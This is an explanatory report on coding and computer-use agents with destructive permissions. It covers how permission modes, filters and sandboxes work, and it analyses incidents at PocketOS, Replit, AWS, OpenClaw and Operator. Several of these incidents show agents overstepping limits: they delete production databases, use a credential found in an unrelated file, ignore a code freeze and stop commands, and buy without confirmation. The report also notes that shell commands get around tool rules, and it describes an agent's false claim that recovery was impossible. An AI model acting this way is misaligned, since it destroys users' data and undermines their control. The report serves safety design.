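# Coding and computer-use agents with destructive permissions: what the incidents of 2024 to 2026 show about approval and delegation

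## How an agent acts on a computer and who gives it permission

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by issuing commands, editing files or operating software, with little or no human help between steps. Given a request in plain English, a coding agent reads the files in a programmer's project, changes them, runs the tests and tries again when a test fails. Computer-use agents work through a screen, a browser or an office application, much as a person would. The best-known coding agents in 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Such products have millions of users, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026).

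An agent that can change files can also destroy them. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their file access or being vulnerable to such misuse. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, ranging from overwritten source code to wiped drives. The usual safeguard is the permission prompt, a request for the user to allow or refuse a single action before it runs. Most of the debate about these agents is about how often users should get these prompts, and what safeguard should replace them when nobody is asked.

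### One task, step by step

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, opens files and starts programs in response to that text, so the harness can also check those actions.

Suppose a programmer starts an agent in a project folder and asks it to fix a failing date test. The harness sends this request to the model along with a list of tools and a description of each. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, the call requests the file that contains the failing test. The harness checks the call against its settings, then runs it, asks the user for approval, or blocks it. Most settings allow reads, so the harness returns the file's contents to the model. Next the model proposes an edit, which the harness may show to the user before going ahead. If the user approves, the harness writes the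 file and reports back to the model. The model then proposes running the tests and uses their output to choose its next step. This cycle is called the agent loop, and Zhong and colleagues note that one session can repeat it hundreds of times.

If an action is refused, the refusal also goes back to the model, and the loop continues. In Cursor's *Run Modes*, an agent whose call is blocked can try another approach or persist with the call, in which case the user gets a prompt. A block therefore stops one action but not the task, and the model may find a different command that reaches the same goal.

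### Built-in tools, the shell and the screen

Harnesses give the model two ways to work with files. The first is a short list of built-in tools for operations such as reading, searching and editing a file. The harness's developers wrote each tool, so the harness can determine exactly which file a call will affect. The second is the shell, a text interface for running typed commands. An agent can use it to start any program on the machine, such as a test runner, a package installer, a database client, or `rm`, which deletes files without sending them to a recycle bin. Agents need the shell because no list of built-in tools could cover ordinary programming work.

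An agent's shell commands normally run with the user's own rights, so the agent can delete anything the user could. Those rights often extend past the machine, because developers keep credentials on it (passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them act on another system). The damage a command can do then depends largely on which system a credential opens. Production is the live system that customers use, while a test environment is a separate copy where developers can break things without customers noticing. A command that empties a database table can be identical in both, and only the address and the credential determine whether anyone outside the company loses data.

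Computer-use agents can also operate other applications and websites. On a Mac, Codex needs two system permissions for computer use, Screen Recording and Accessibility, according to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*. Screen Recording lets a program see what is on display, and Accessibility lets it operate the controls of other applications. In a browser, the agent usually needs no password. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, notes that Claude Code uses browser sessions in which the user is already logged in, and that it connects to outside services under the user's identity. The website therefore treats the agent's clicks as the user's. An agent can also reach a mailbox or calendar through a direct connection, without using the screen, and permissions for these connections tend to be coarser. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes one option under which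 ChatGPT always asks, and another under which it reads freely but asks before making changes.

### Rules, filters and sandboxes

Zhong and colleagues sort the guardrails in current harnesses into three types.

Rules on built-in tools can allow an operation, block it or require approval, depending on the tool and the file. They are reliable for those tools because the harness carries out the operation itself, but they do not apply to the shell. If a rule blocks the agent from reading a file with the built-in reader, the agent can still print the file with the shell command `cat`. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 of their 290 reports.

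Before a shell command runs, the harness checks its text against patterns, some of which let the command pass and some of which trigger a prompt or a refusal. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in Copilot and 75 in Gemini CLI, but none in Cursor. These filters check only the wording of a command, not its effect. A list that blocks `rm` does not block a line of Python that deletes the same file, and an innocent-looking build command can run a script that nobody has read. Microsoft, whose editor VS Code hosts Copilot, calls automatic approval of terminal commands "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" in *Manage approvals and permissions*.

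A sandbox limits which files and networks a command can reach, however the command is worded. The operating system enforces the limit, and OpenAI notes that it also applies to programs the command starts, such as package managers and test runners. This makes the sandbox the strongest of the three. However, legitimate work often needs something outside the sandbox, and when a command fails for this reason, many harnesses offer to rerun it without the sandbox. The agent also keeps its full power inside the sandbox, so a sandbox around a project folder does not protect the files in that folder.

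An approval prompt lets the user decide whether an action starts, while a sandbox limits what the action can access or change once it is running. A user can have either without the other, which is one reason the products are hard to compare.

### What runs unasked

The products offer a similar range of permission modes under different names. At one end, the user approves nearly every action. At the other end, auto-approve, also called bypass or YOLO mode, runs actions without asking a person or having a second model check them. Model review falls between the two, and in this mode a second model, rather than the user, allows or blocks an action.

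| Mode | What runs without asking the user | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | File reads and, in some products, commands that only read | Claude Code Manual; Gemini CLI Default; Copilot Manual permissions |
| Edits accepted | Reads and file edits; in Claude Code also simple file commands inside the working folder, including deletion | Claude Code acceptEdits; Gemini CLI Auto-edit |
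| Free inside a sandbox | Edits and routine commands in the project folder, with the network closed or restricted | Codex Default Permissions; Cursor Allowlist with sandboxing on |
| Model review | Whatever the second model allows, plus actions that the product lets through without review | Claude Code auto; Codex Auto-review; Cursor Auto-review; Copilot Assisted permissions |
| Auto-approve | Everything, with a few exceptions in some products | Claude Code bypassPermissions; Codex Full Access; Cursor Run Everything; Gemini CLI YOLO; Copilot Allow all |

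Two other Claude Code modes fit the scale less neatly. In plan mode, the agent explores and writes a proposal, but normally doesn't edit the source files until the user approves the proposal. In dontAsk mode, meant for scripts, the harness refuses any action that would otherwise prompt the user for approval.

The default approval settings differ between products. Copilot and Gemini CLI both start in manual approval. Google's *Policy engine* says that Gemini CLI lets the agent read files without asking but requires the user's approval for file writes and shell commands. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reported that Google is folding Gemini CLI into a successor, Antigravity CLI. Codex starts from the sandbox. For a folder under version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends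 letting the agent edit files and run commands inside the folder without asking, and prompting the user only when it wants to leave the folder or use the network. For a folder without version control, it recommends read-only access, which is sensible because mistakes there are much harder to reverse. Cursor made model review its recommended default in May 2026, a week after it withdrew its "Ask Every Time" mode from new users, who can get the same effect with an empty allowlist. Claude Code now starts in model review too, because Anthropic made auto mode the built-in default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

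In three of the five products, then, a new user who keeps the default settings does not approve each action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval at run time. They also wrote that no deployed system relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. That is no longer true of Claude Code and Cursor under their current default settings, at least for the actions that their reviewing models let through.

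### The same clean-up under three settings

In a harmless example, a user asks Claude Code to delete the seven September logs from a project's log subfolder, which the user names. The agent lists the subfolder's contents, finds the seven files and proposes an `rm` command that names each one.

Under manual approval, the agent runs the listing command without asking, because it only reads. Before the deletion, a prompt shows the command and waits for the user's answer, so the user can compare the seven names with what they meant to delete. When auto mode is available, the prompt also lets the user approve the deletion and switch the session to auto mode with one keystroke, which hands over the approval decisions that follow.

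Under model review, a model weighs the command against the user's request and a list of things to block, and the user sees no prompt. Anthropic's list includes the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, which covers these logs. But a user can clear a block by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The user did both here, so the command should pass. The reviewer would have had much better grounds to block it if the user had only asked the agent to tidy up the project. If the agent had written the target as a variable whose value the reviewer could not see, the default rules would have blocked the deletion until the agent spelled out the path.

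Under auto-approve, the command runs at once. Claude Code still stops for a few commands, such as one that would delete the entire home directory, but not for one that deletes seven logs.

All three settings delete the same seven files, and as long as the agent's list is right, the user has no reason to prefer the slowest. If the list had also included an eighth file that the user wanted to keep, manual approval would have shown the user its name before the deletion. Model review would have compared the file with the user's request and might have caught the mistake. Auto-approve would have deleted the file without either check.

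The edits-accepted mode would let the agent delete the seven logs without a prompt, which a user might not expect from its name. The summary table in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives creating, moving and copying files as examples of allowed commands, but the fuller list also includes `rm` and `rmdir`. Among other products, Gemini CLI would ask in its default mode, as it does for shell commands generally. Copilot asks before `rm` by default, although Microsoft warns that the harness can approve a sandboxed command before checking that rule. Codex would ordinarily go ahead, because the files are inside the project folder. Cursor has a separate protection against automatic deletion that can require approval even when the mode would not.

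### Who gives the permission

The vendor makes the first decision about an agent's permissions by choosing the default. The user can then change the mode or answer prompts one by one. In Copilot, a user can approve a command once, for the session, or always. Microsoft explains that approving the opening words of a command also covers any arguments that follow them. An "always" approval remains in effect after a restart, so the agent may act months later on a permission the user no longer remembers giving.

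A project's files can also include settings, which are shared with everyone who works on it. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can start a terminal session in manual approval but not in auto mode or bypass mode. Without that limit, the settings in a folder downloaded from a stranger could turn off the checks on the agent that opens it.

Employers can overrule all of this. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators forbid auto-approve in Copilot's command-line tool and in VS Code. In Gemini CLI, when rules conflict, the one with the highest score applies. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, which the harness divides by 1,000 and adds to a base number: 1 for Google's built-in rules, 4 for the user's and 5 for the administrator's. A user's rule can therefore score at most 4.999, while an administrator's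 scores at least 5.000. A user's rule against a command can also outrank the built-in rule that allows everything in YOLO mode, provided the user has not limited it to other modes.

An agent may run overnight or as part of an automated build, with nobody available to approve its actions. In such runs, Gemini CLI treats "ask the user" as a refusal, and Claude Code's script mode denies any tool call that needs approval unless someone has set up a rule or another mechanism to approve it. Cursor's cloud agents instead act without asking for approval, each on a dedicated machine separate from the user's computer.

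## Power the user granted, power the agent inherited and power it found

How much an agent can destroy if nobody stops it depends largely on the credentials it can reach. Users can see their permission mode on the screen but not a list of the credentials stored on the same laptop, and at least one company learned what one of its own tokens could do only after an agent had used it.

An agent can get destructive power in three ways. The user may grant it, by giving the agent an account or a credential for the task. The agent may inherit it, by running under a person's identity with all of that person's rights, whether or not the task needs them. Or the agent may find it, by coming across and using a credential that nobody gave it for the task. These overlap, since an agent can only find credentials in files that its user's rights let it open. They differ mainly in how much work it takes to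 discover the power beforehand. Granted power appears in the user's instruction. To learn what an agent will inherit, the user has to look up the rights of their own account. To rule out found power, someone has to search every file the agent can open and work out what each credential in those files gives access to.

### An account with administrator rights

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wanted to reach his desktop computer from his laptop but did not know its address on the local network. He had a small harness around Claude that let the model run shell commands and read the results. He asked Claude to find the desktop and log in under the username buck, using SSH, the standard way of opening a shell on another computer. In a post quoted by Neowin (no date given), he said he then walked away and forgot about it.

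When Shlegeris came back ten minutes later, the agent had found the desktop, logged in and carried on. It had looked over the system, started upgrading software, including the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and investigated why the upgrade was slow. When the machine did not pick up the new kernel, the agent had edited the settings of the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system. By then Shlegeris was "amused enough to just let it continue". Afterwards, the computer would no longer start. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, the agent needed no password because SSH keys let it in, and the account "buck" could run commands as administrator.

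Shlegeris had asked only for a connection, so everything the agent did after logging in was overreach. But he had the authority to grant the power it used, and he granted it by setting up the harness, which evidently did not wait for his approval, and by naming the account. An ordinary SSH login isn't limited to a particular purpose, so whoever logs in as buck can do whatever buck can do. If he had named an account without administrator rights, the same agent could still have looked around, but it could not have replaced the kernel or changed the bootloader.

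He was also watching by the end, but the machine still broke. Neowin cited this as a reason not to put all the blame on the AI, which is fair, although his post doesn't make clear whether he could still have saved the computer at that point.

### A role broader than expected

An agent that runs under a person's account inherits that person's permissions without anyone having to grant them separately. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article that drew on four people familiar with the matter, reported that one AWS system was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes to it. Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

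Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave them the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes, but in this case they did not, so Kiro had an engineer's permissions without the usual check. Nobody at Amazon had to decide that an AI agent should be able to delete a live system, because Kiro inherited that power from the engineer.

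Amazon replied the next day that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to study their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions. The Decoder placed the region in mainland China. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before any action. Amazon did not say whether that default was on at the time or whether anyone approved the deletion.

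Both accounts say that an agent acted with an engineer's permissions and that no second person had to approve, and Amazon itself says the permissions were too broad. They disagree about which of these facts caused the outage. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It is right that the outage could not have happened without the faulty role, but a person with that role would not necessarily have caused it. An engineer fixing a billing tool might well have tried something smaller than deleting the environment.

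There is little good public evidence on whether agents attempt drastic repairs more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that there had been at least two such outages, "small but entirely foreseeable", and other employees tied the earlier one to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said that both were user error and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the earlier event happened somewhere that AWS customers never see. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had held a "deep dive" meeting after a series of outages on its website and app. Press reports had linked at least one of those outages to AI-assisted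 changes.

Amazon's version makes the stronger case for worrying about credentials. If the engineer's permissions were broader than expected, whoever let Kiro proceed was judging the risk by the permissions they thought the engineer had. Even a careful approver would have been mistaken about what Kiro could delete.

### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, PocketOS's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

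The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage for data such as a database, rather than report the problem and wait. To do this it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single request from the shell with `curl`, containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's API deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

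Deleting the volume removed the live database and the backups Crane could see. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he posted about the incident, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the firms were working again on old data with large gaps, but Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Later coverage repeated the 30-hour figure, which is how long he had waited for that answer.

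The missing data came back on Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quoted Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also said it took 30 minutes, counting from when his team connected with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, gave the company's public explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that Railway keeps off-site copies of customers' data in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The data was recoverable all along, but only by Railway, and Crane could not see that.

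The evidence on why the agent deleted anything is weaker. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Crane called this a confession. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, objected that a model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from whatever is in its context, including the rules it broke. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* urged similar caution. Such text is poor evidence of how the model came to act. The point about a shared volume is more useful, because a person could check it against PocketOS's set-up. A commenter on Hacker News concluded from Crane's post that staging and production used one volume. If so, a single request made during routine work in the test environment could always have deleted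 the live data.

Some readers told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. He answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it", Information Age reported. He was right that the agent had found the token, but it could open the file only because of rights it had inherited. Railway could not have told whether the agent had been given the token or had found it. Abdelwahab wrote that the API treated the request exactly like one from a command-line tool or an automated build.

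In another post, which a Hacker News commenter quoted, Crane also said the session was in plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves the agent's plan. One commenter accused him of lying, while others said they had seen agents make changes in plan mode, and nobody in the thread had a log that could settle it. If Crane was right, one of the product's most cautious settings did not stop the agent from making changes that a token within its reach allowed.

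### Who was at fault at PocketOS

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands and recommended human approval for privileged operations, yet its agent broke written rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because they were part of the platform's design and affected every customer with live data on it. Railway's API deleted production data without confirmation, every token had full permissions, and deleting the original data also deleted its backups. Railway had also promoted a new way of connecting AI agents to the platform the day before. Railway responded to Crane, but Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, and Leib had asked both for comment.

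Abdelwahab contradicted Crane about tokens. Railway did offer narrower ones, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the widest scope available. He conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. The Daily WTF's writer created a project token, the narrowest type, and found that it could still do anything within its environment. So Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited to one environment, but he seems to have been right that they could not be limited to one kind of operation. Any token that could change production domains could also delete production volumes. The finer permissions that Abdelwahab described were for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

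Programmers were most scornful of Crane's complaint that the API did not ask for confirmation. Several pointed out that APIs are for programs, so nobody would be there to type "DELETE", and others added that the agent would simply have confirmed. Both objections hold for a confirmation that the agent can complete, but Crane had asked for one that it could not, such as a text message or an email to a person. A better objection in the same thread was that companies automate deletions for good reasons, and requiring a human to approve each one would make that automation useless. Some commenters therefore preferred delays and narrower permissions. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the older API route that the agent used gave them no time. Railway closed that gap within days.

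The harshest critics put most of the blame on PocketOS. The Daily WTF called the incident "also a PocketOS failure". The company had left a powerful key where an agent could read it, had relied on one provider for both its data and its recent backups, and had missed a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Commenters on Hacker News cited the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the rights its job requires. These criticisms are sound. The Daily WTF also suggested that PocketOS had switched off Cursor's protections by putting Railway's agent tools on an allowlist, but this is doubtful. The site gave no source, and the request that Crane published went through the shell, which approvals for those tools would not have covered.

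Crane accepted part of the blame, saying in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* that the company's mistake was "having a production key on our computer". He also compared the advertised safeguards to car airbags that turn out not to exist. The comparison fits Cursor better than Railway, because Cursor had advertised protection against this kind of command, while Railway had documented what would happen to the backups, even if few customers would read that far.

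Asking what would have happened without each link in the chain makes the dispute easier to judge.

| What might have been different | Who could have changed it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports the credential mismatch and stops | Anthropic and Cursor | No deletion |
| Cursor holds the request until a person approves it | Cursor, or PocketOS through its settings | Depends on whether the person recognises the volume from its ID |
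| No Railway token on the computer | PocketOS | No deletion by this route |
| A token that can only change domains | Railway | The API refuses the request |
| A token that works only in staging | PocketOS | Uncertain, if staging and production shared a volume |
| Separate volumes for staging and production | PocketOS | If the agent was aiming at staging, only test data lost |
| A 48-hour delay on deletions through the API | Railway | Crane undoes the deletion himself |
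| A recent backup with another provider | PocketOS | The deletion happens, but the company restores recent data |

Each of the three companies could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller, so none can blame the others for all of it. The row about approval also shows why the credential matters more than the permission setting. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, and a person in a hurry who knew the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it. A token that couldn't delete volumes would have stopped the request whether or not anyone was paying attention. Crane told Leib he had thought the company was protected, and he could hardly have known otherwise from the permissions he remembered giving.

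An agent with no credentials can still wipe its user's own files. Credentials matter most when the loss falls on people other than the user, such as the rental firms' customers on that Saturday morning.

### The right command on the wrong database

A report from the summer of 2026 is harder to classify than the earlier cases, in which the agent did something its user had not asked for. A developer had given Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, write access to a production database. According to reports collected by the AI Incident Database, the agent ran a migration command that was intended for a disposable test database but wiped the production database instead. The developer, a self-described "vibe coder" (someone who lets AI write the code and rarely reads it), complained that weaker models had never done this on the same project. Few details are available, and it is unclear whether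 anyone approved the command.

A migration changes a database's structure to match the project's code. Some migration commands empty the database and rebuild it, which is routine on a test copy but would destroy the data in a live one. The command here began with `prisma`, a common migration tool. Prisma usually reads the database's address from a settings file or an environment variable, not from the command itself.

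The Opus 5 case is unusual because the developer would have had no grounds to object if the command had reached the right database, since people create disposable databases in order to wipe them. At PocketOS, the user could have objected even if the agent had been right about its target, because nobody had asked it to delete any volume, in staging or anywhere else. Shlegeris's agent was on the right computer but did things there that he had not requested.

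Whether permission for an action covers a mistaken target depends on what the permission attaches to. A user who says "reset the test database" gives permission under a description, and the production database does not fit that description. A harness more crudely attaches permission to the command as written, whether a rule or the user's click allowed it. A migration that hits production may therefore be fully authorised by the harness's standard and unauthorised by the user's.

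The user's standard is better for deciding what somebody agreed to. A tenant who hires a firm to clear out flat 12 has not agreed to have flat 21 cleared, even if the crew made an honest mistake about the number. Permission still covers the ordinary risks of the action the user chose, so a bad outcome alone doesn't show that the agent went beyond it. If a migration garbles the test data, the developer who asked for the migration has to live with that. But wiping a different database is a separate action, and the developer didn't agree to it by accepting the risks of the migration.

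A user can be partly to blame for an action they did not permit. A tenant who gave the crew keys to both flats, and paperwork with the wrong number on it, would bear a good part of the responsibility. The Opus 5 developer had given the agent write access to production, and if the project's settings also pointed there, the developer's mistake led to the agent's. The case is harder if the developer only said "run the migration" without mentioning a database. That request plausibly covers whatever database the project is set up to use, in which case the agent did what it was asked.

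The distinction also affects which safeguards can help. Telling an agent to stay within its task limits the damage from overreach if the agent follows the instruction. But an agent that has mistaken a production database for a test database may already be following it. A rule never to touch production would not obviously help either, because the agent has no reason to apply it. Withholding the production credential works even when the agent is wrong about which database it is using.

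## Why a written instruction is not an enforced limit

A user who wants to keep an agent away from production can withhold the credential or tell the agent to stay away. The instruction becomes part of the model's context, where it is one of many influences on the next action. An enforced limit works outside the model. The harness or platform blocks the action, or holds it until a person approves, regardless of the model's output.

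People confuse written instructions with enforced limits partly because they can write both in almost the same words. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md, where developers keep standing instructions for a project. If a developer writes "never run npm publish" in that file, the model will probably not run the command, which releases a package to the public. If the developer adds a deny rule for the command to the settings, the harness blocks it when the model proposes it.

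A request for approval can come from the harness or from the model. A harness that requires approval for deletions shows a permission prompt even if the model would not have asked. A model that has only been instructed to ask first must identify when approval is needed and write the question itself. The two requests may look much the same on screen, so the user may not learn which kind they were relying on until the model deletes something without asking.

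### The code freeze at Replit

Replit is an online service where people build and publish software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, began using it in July 2025 and posted about it almost daily. On 17 July he called it the most addictive app he had ever used, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). By the next day he was complaining of fake data and fake reports.

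Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze" and wrote that there were to be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". On the ninth day of the project he found that the agent had deleted the live database, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. In screenshots described in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent stated that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because the database appeared empty. `db:push` is a common name for a migration script, so a filter for words like "delete" would not have blocked the command.

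Fortune described Lemkin's freeze as a protective measure intended to prevent changes to production systems, but nothing in Replit enforced it. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* explained that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible, and that development and production shared a single database, which SaaStr had not realised. The freeze was therefore only a written instruction to a model that could write to the live data. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds of his posting that nobody could enforce one.

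The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Both statements were false, and Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback. SaaStr called this deception but also wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so the agent may just have produced a plausible wrong answer. SaaStr also accused the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but in the exchange that Tom's Hardware quoted, the agent confirmed the deletion when Lemkin asked. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is no better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession". Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the claim about recovery.

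The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* was less sympathetic, pointing out that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts, that "production" was a grand word for a quickly made pet project, and that Replit's quick-start guide said rollbacks covered databases. The missing prompts matter because outsiders cannot check how he worded the freeze. It is also unclear what his eleven warnings in capital letters, the best-known detail, were about. SaaStr connected them with the freeze, while The Register reported them alongside a different complaint, that the agent had created a 4,000-record database of fictional people.

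Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged on 20 July that an agent in development had deleted production data. He wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollbacks, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a planning-only mode.

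Separating the development and production databases is the change that would have saved Lemkin's records, because it works even if the agent disobeys instructions. According to Replit's *Development and production*, agent sessions now connect to the development database, and for most apps the agent can read production data only through a read-only copy. An agent that ignores a freeze could still damage the code or the test data. SaaStr doubted that planning-only mode would enforce a freeze, and thought other vibe-coding platforms had the same problem.

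### An instruction lost in a long session

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used it on her email. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, she said she had asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

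The agent began deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows it labelling one step a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not already on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands kept running. She could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails.

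Yue blamed compaction. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Anything the summary omits is no longer in the model's input. Her workflow had succeeded for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary omitted her instruction to wait.

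Compaction explains why the instruction stopped holding the agent back, but not why the agent tried to delete anything when Yue had asked only for suggestions. Someone on X suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had removed all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and said, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". Compaction is also a poor explanation for why her stop messages failed, since they were new. Her account doesn't show whether the harness held them back until the agent finished its current work or the model received them and carried on.

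Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The agent later reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory, which required it to show the plan and get explicit approval before executing. A rule in a saved file may survive compaction better than a line in a chat, provided the harness reloads the file. But the new rule is still an instruction, so a deletion command would run if the model issued one.

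### Operator's missing question

OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, in January 2025. It was supposed to ask the user before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. In a column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he wrote that he had logged it in to grocery services without thinking that this also let it use his saved credit cards.

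Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a tip, a priority fee and other charges. The total was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

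For purchases, the safeguard depended on the model following an instruction. In Operator's system prompt, OpenAI instructed it to ask before the last step of any task with external side effects. Willison (2025) published that passage after a security researcher, Johann Rehberger, obtained the prompt. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published the day Operator launched, reported that in a test of 607 tasks the model asked, on average, 92% of the times it should have.

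Operator also had a safeguard that did not depend on the model asking for confirmation. On certain sites, such as email services, "watch mode" automatically paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. It evidently did not apply to Fowler's Instacart session, since the agent did not stop when he walked away. OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card*, which covers a later model for Operator, still describes confirmation before a purchase as something the company "aims" to have the model do.

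### Ignored or evicted

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports. In 56 of them, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. The model ignored the instruction in 38 of these, and compaction had removed it from the context in 28. These counts add up to 66, so at least ten reports involved both.

Lemkin's agent probably ignored the freeze, since it could quote the directive back to him afterwards. Yue's agent, if her diagnosis is right, no longer had her instruction. The two failures look the same to a user, but the remedies differ. Better training may teach a model to ignore fewer instructions, but as Zhong and colleagues point out, a better model alone cannot solve eviction, because the instruction is no longer in its context. The harness would have to store the user's prohibitions separately from the summary and reload them word for word, and even then the model could ignore them.

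### How many written rules a harness could enforce

Users could avoid both problems by turning their instructions into settings, where suitable settings exist. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) measured how often Claude Code has them. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must", "never" and "do not". A language model classified 870 of these as security rules because breaking them could, for example, expose data, interrupt a system or bypass a required approval. It then judged whether a built-in control, such as a deny rule or a sandbox setting, could enforce each rule without added code. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180 to check the model's work.

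The model matched 16.6% of the security rules to a control, but that figure was too high. The model tended to count any control that could block the command, even one that could not express the rule's condition. The practitioners' agreed labels required a control to cover the whole rule: the action, the target, the condition and who must approve. By that standard, Yan estimated that only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 6.7%.

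The harness can enforce "Commit and push only when asked" by prompting the user for approval before each of those commands. It cannot enforce "Delete the team only after all members have shut down" because it has no way to check whether they have shut down. Permission rules cannot enforce "Never commit secrets" either, because they can match commands and file paths but do not inspect the contents of a commit.

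Developers can probably enforce more than one rule in twenty. Yan did not count controls that would also block many safe actions, though a developer might accept such a control to protect a production database. Yan also excluded hooks, which are checks that developers can attach to the harness, often by writing a script. Some of the rules concern the code an agent writes rather than the commands it runs. The model's generous count was 31.5% for rules about destructive commands and 6.9% for rules about authorisation and approval, although the model and the human annotator often put rules in different categories.

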